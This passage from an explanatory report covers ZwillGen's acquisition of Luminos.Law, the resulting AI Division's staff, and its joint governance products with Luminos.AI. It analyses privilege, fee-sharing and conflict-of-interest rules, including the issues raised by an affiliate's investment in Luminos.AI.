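The change probably came between June and October 2026, though no dated announcement of it has turned up. It may have been only partial, since in November M13 still described the company's product as software for legal and governance teams, but that entry may have been out of date.

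The firm originally combined testing with legal advice partly to keep the results under privilege, and that reason is weaker in the new market. In November, LuminosAI's home page offered a report that users could share with a manager, an IT team or anyone else who asked whether they had tested their agent. A marketing manager who runs the test without a lawyer would not ordinarily have privilege over the results. If the agent fails the test and the company deploys it anyway, the report could help someone who later sues.

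## What did ZwillGen acquire, and what happened to the firm's people and work?

ZwillGen closed its acquisition of Luminos.Law on December 31, 2024, and turned the team into a new AI Division. Luminos.AI, the software company, was not part of the sale. It has since sold products written by the division's lawyers, and an affiliate of ZwillGen has invested in it.

### The buyer and the deal

Marc Zwillinger, a former cybercrime prosecutor at the US Department of Justice, and Christian Genetski founded ZwillGen in Washington in 2010. The firm practised as Zwillinger Genetski LLP until 2011, according to ZwillGen's own history. Andrews reported in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law* that Genetski had since become president of FanDuel, an online gambling company. At the time of the deal, ZwillGen had more than forty lawyers in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Its clients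 included Airbnb, DoorDash and The New York Times, according to JD Journal's *ZwillGen Expands into AI and Privacy Law with Strategic Acquisition*.

Zwillinger told Andrews that talks began in autumn 2024 and that the deal closed on 31 December. ZwillGen (2025) announced it on 8 January 2025. A note that ZwillGen later added to an old Luminos.Law post dates the acquisition to 8 January, and its 2026 press release places it in 2025. Both probably use the announcement date, so Zwillinger's account is the better source for the closing date.

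ZwillGen called the deal a "group acquisition" of lawyers, data scientists, "proprietary processes" and technology from Luminos.Law LLP, which could mean that a team changed firms and brought its methods along. Other accounts describe the purchase of a whole firm. Law360's headline was *ZwillGen Acquires DC Boutique, Launches AI Division*, M13 wrote that Burt sold the law firm to ZwillGen, and ZwillGen itself referred in a later note to acquiring the LLP.

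The difference matters mainly for old obligations. A buyer that takes over a partnership usually takes on its debts and any claims against it, but can usually avoid them by hiring the people and buying selected assets instead. Neither firm has published the agreement, so it is unclear who would be liable for a faulty audit from 2021, for example. It is also unclear what happened to the LLP. ZwillGen's biography of Burt describes Luminos.Law as now operating as the AI Division, which implies that it no longer practises separately, but the partners could have dissolved the LLP or kept it as a shell.

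It is also hard to tell what technology ZwillGen bought, because the old firm's software had gone to Luminos.AI eight months earlier. The law firm may have retained testing code and templates for its own audits. Leong told Andrews that the sale would not affect Luminos.AI. LuminosAI congratulated both firms in *ZwillGen Acquires Luminos.Law* (2025) and said it would go on serving its own customers.

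ZwillGen did not disclose the deal's value, according to Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025). JD Journal counted six lawyers and data scientists moving to ZwillGen. That is the only headcount for the law firm from any point in its history, and the firm may have had others who did not move.

### What each side wanted

ZwillGen already advised companies on AI law, but Zwillinger told Andrews that testing their systems was "a capacity we didn't have before" and that clients would want it. He expected 2025 to be largely about whether companies' claims about AI were accurate and whether they could back them up, whoever was running the federal government.

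The legal basis for that prediction was the Federal Trade Commission's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. If a company advertises its hiring software as unbiased but has no evidence for the claim, the commission can treat it as deceptive. A bias test can supply that evidence, and companies need it whether or not Congress passes an AI law. Zwillinger had less support for the statement in the announcement that regulators were "increasingly requiring" technical assessments, audits and certifications. Some requirements were growing, particularly in the states and the European Union, but federal ones could disappear quickly. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, twelve days after the announcement, but ZwillGen's page on its AI practice, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the order among the sources of testing requirements after July 2025.

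The deal appealed to Leong because it offered more resources and a chance to work on AI more broadly. She said in the announcement that the two firms had found they shared clients. As a larger firm, ZwillGen could also do more for a client after a test went badly. It handles litigation and regulators' inquiries about AI, whereas Burt had left open whether BNH.AI would defend companies in court when the firm launched.

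### Who works in the AI Division?

Leong leads the division, and at least three other people from Luminos.Law work there. Each date below is the latest for which a published page confirms the person's role.

| Person | Position at Luminos.Law | Position at ZwillGen | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brenda Leong | Managing partner | Director, AI Division | September 2026 |
| Jey Kumarasamy | Senior associate | Legal director, AI Division | August 2026 |
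| Andrew Eichen | Associate | Attorney, AI Division | August 2026 |
| Setu Loomba | Unspecified | Data scientist, AI Division | September 2026 |
| Christina Fouche | None listed | Operations manager, AI Division | August 2026 |
| Andrew Burt | Co-founder, former managing partner | Legal adviser | November 2025 |

The news on ZwillGen's home page includes Leong's comments on deepfakes. Eichen, who specialises in red teaming, had also worked at the law firm Venable, according to ZwillGen's *Andrew Eichen*. That biography dates from November 2025, and Corporate Compliance Insights' *Andrew Eichen* still listed him in the division in August 2026. Loomba took a master's degree in computational analysis and public policy in 2024 and has worked on particle physics and gerrymandering, according to ZwillGen's *Setu Loomba*. Fouche came from a small Atlanta law firm, according to ZwillGen's *Christina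 Fouche*.

JD Journal reported that Burt would advise the AI Division while concentrating on Luminos.AI. ZwillGen's biography of him describes his role more broadly, as a legal adviser at the firm. Neither source says how much work this involves or whether ZwillGen pays him.

The division's data scientists are probably employees rather than shareholders. Chambers and Partners' *ZwillGen PLLC*, a profile that ZwillGen supplied, reports that ten shareholders lead the firm but names only Zwillinger. Loomba's title is "Data Scientist", and by July 2026 the menu on ZwillGen's blog page *Generative AI* listed "Technologists" separately from "Attorneys". This evidence doesn't rule out a nonlawyer shareholder, which Rule 5.4(b) would allow in the District if the firm met the rule's conditions. But Loomba is based in Chicago, and ZwillGen also has offices in New York and San Francisco. Illinois, New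 York and California have all followed the general ban on nonlawyer partners, so making a data scientist a shareholder would be difficult for a firm that practises in all of them.

ZwillGen's biography of Leong says the division was designed for "a partnership between lawyers and data scientists". BNH.AI was literally such a partnership in 2020, with Hall as a partner. At ZwillGen, the phrase seems to describe how the two groups work together.

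### The work since the sale

The division continues the old firm's model audits and red teaming. ZwillGen says it often completes an assessment within weeks and offers flat fees and monthly retainers as well as hourly rates.

Kumarasamy leads technical assessments of systems ranging from customised products to the large language models that other products are built on. Clients often place him in their product and engineering teams, according to his ZwillGen biography. This is close to the founders' original idea, since a lawyer who understands the code can raise a problem before the product is finished. Working inside these teams also makes privilege harder to establish, because a court may treat some of the lawyer's advice as engineering or business advice.

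ZwillGen offers privileged assessments, and says many clients also use its audits and red teaming to show the public how well they manage AI risk. These uses can conflict, because publishing findings from a privileged report generally waives privilege over what is published, and sometimes over related material. A company that wants a public certificate would do well to commission it separately from the confidential test that finds the faults.

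### The ZwillGen Law Library

In July 2025, ZwillGen and the software company Luminos.AI launched the ZwillGen Law Library, a set of risk assessment forms inside Luminos.AI's platform (ZwillGen, 2025). ZwillGen's lawyers write the forms and update them as the law changes. According to *Announcing the ZwillGen Law Library* (Burt, 2025), the forms cover the EU AI Act, state AI laws, chatbots, bias testing and de-identification.

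Suppose a personnel department wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. Under the process Burt described, the review would go roughly like this:

1. A member of staff fills in the form for that kind of system.
2. The platform can run bias tests on the system or its data as part of the same form.
3. It uses the answers to sort the system by risk.
4. It clears a low-risk system before any legal review and sends a riskier one to the company's own lawyers or to ZwillGen.

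By September 2026, LuminosAI's *ZwillGen AI Governance* was offering the forms individually or as a complete library. In its example of the sorting rules, the platform would document low-risk systems without review, send medium-risk systems to in-house lawyers and send high-risk systems to outside counsel, shown as ZwillGen.

The main benefit is that lawyers can spend their time on the systems most likely to cause trouble. But a wrong answer on the form could keep a risky system from reaching them. For example, someone who doesn't know that a vendor's tool uses postcodes, which can stand in for race, may describe it as harmless. A company could check for such mistakes by having a lawyer review a random sample of the systems the platform cleared.

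Burt wrote that customers can assert legal privilege over every step. That claim is weakest for low-risk systems, because it is hard to argue that a record no lawyer reads is a request for legal advice. It is also not obvious that buying a form makes a Luminos.AI customer a client of ZwillGen. Zwillinger distinguished the two services at the launch, saying the firm would continue to advise on individual assessments and product launches.

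### The Automated AI Governance Package

On 3 March 2026, ZwillGen and Luminos.AI launched the Automated AI Governance Package, which gives companies rules on who may use AI, for what, and with whose approval. ZwillGen's lawyers prepare AI policies and procedures, a vendor screening process, incident response plans and suggested contract language. The client then uses the platform to put these into practice, for instance by requiring an assessment before anyone deploys a new tool.

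In *Companies pair up to release Automated AI Governance Package*, Burt told LaCasse that companies new to AI first need to know what a governance programme should contain, which they learn from ZwillGen. Once they have a programme, they need to enforce it across many systems, and the software does this. Leong said that current legislation requires so much assessment and documentation that companies struggle to keep up as they adopt AI.

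It is unclear how much of the package ZwillGen writes from scratch for each client. The launch announcement described custom documents fitted to each client's "organizational profile". LuminosAI's product page also promised a tailored programme rather than "a stack of templates", but it called the core documents "ready to deploy". The lawyers most likely adapt standard documents, which is normal practice and would keep the cost down. The companies have not published a price or any results from clients, so it is too early to judge whether the package works better than buying advice and software separately.

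The arrangement must also comply with Rule 5.4(a), the District's ban on sharing legal fees with nonlawyers. If a client makes one payment for the package, ZwillGen must keep its legal fee separate from Luminos.AI's charge for software. The companies have not explained how they divide the money.

### What the investment means for clients

At the end of the March 2026 press release, ZwillGen disclosed that one of its affiliates is an investor in Luminos.AI. It did not name the affiliate or give the size or date of the investment. The affiliate may have joined the funding round that Luminos.AI announced a week before the release. Luminos.AI's list of investors in that round does not name one connected to ZwillGen, but it ends with "and others". The July 2025 announcement of the Law Library did not mention an investment, so the affiliate may have invested later, or ZwillGen may have left it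 out.

Rule 5.4 does not prohibit this investment by a law firm's affiliate in a software company, though it would stop Luminos.AI from owning part of ZwillGen.

Clients have reason to ask whether ZwillGen's advice is independent, because people connected with the firm may profit when its lawyers recommend Luminos.AI's platform and a client buys it. The concern is greater because Burt runs the software company and was also a legal adviser at the law firm until at least November 2025. ZwillGen can also earn money through the platform, since it writes the forms that help decide which systems are high-risk, and the platform can send those systems to ZwillGen for paid review. Clients have some protection because they can set their own rules for this. The recommendation may still be a good one, because Leong's team knows the software unusually well.

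The District's professional rule on conflicts of interest, Rule 1.7, applies when a lawyer's own financial or business interests may reasonably affect the lawyer's judgment on behalf of a client. The lawyer may then act only if the lawyer fully discloses the conflict and its possible consequences, the client gives informed consent, and the lawyer reasonably believes that the representation will still be competent and diligent. The American Bar Association's comments on its model version use almost this situation as an example: a lawyer may not refer clients to a business in which the lawyer has an undisclosed financial interest. Making the investment through an affiliate would not remove the conflict if ZwillGen's lawyers share in the affiliate's profits.

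A stricter provision, Rule 1.8(a), covers business transactions between lawyers and their clients. It requires fair terms disclosed in writing, a reasonable chance to consult an independent lawyer, and the client's written consent. Whether it applies here could depend on how much of Luminos.AI the affiliate owns and who sells the package.

A sentence in a press release would not by itself satisfy either rule, because a client may never read it and it leaves out the size of the interest. In September 2026, LuminosAI's product page carried Leong's endorsement of the package but did not mention the investment, and neither did Burt when he introduced the package. ZwillGen may well fully disclose the interest in its engagement letters, which are private. A client considering the software can ask how large the stake is, whether ZwillGen earns anything from each sale, and which competing products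 its lawyers considered.
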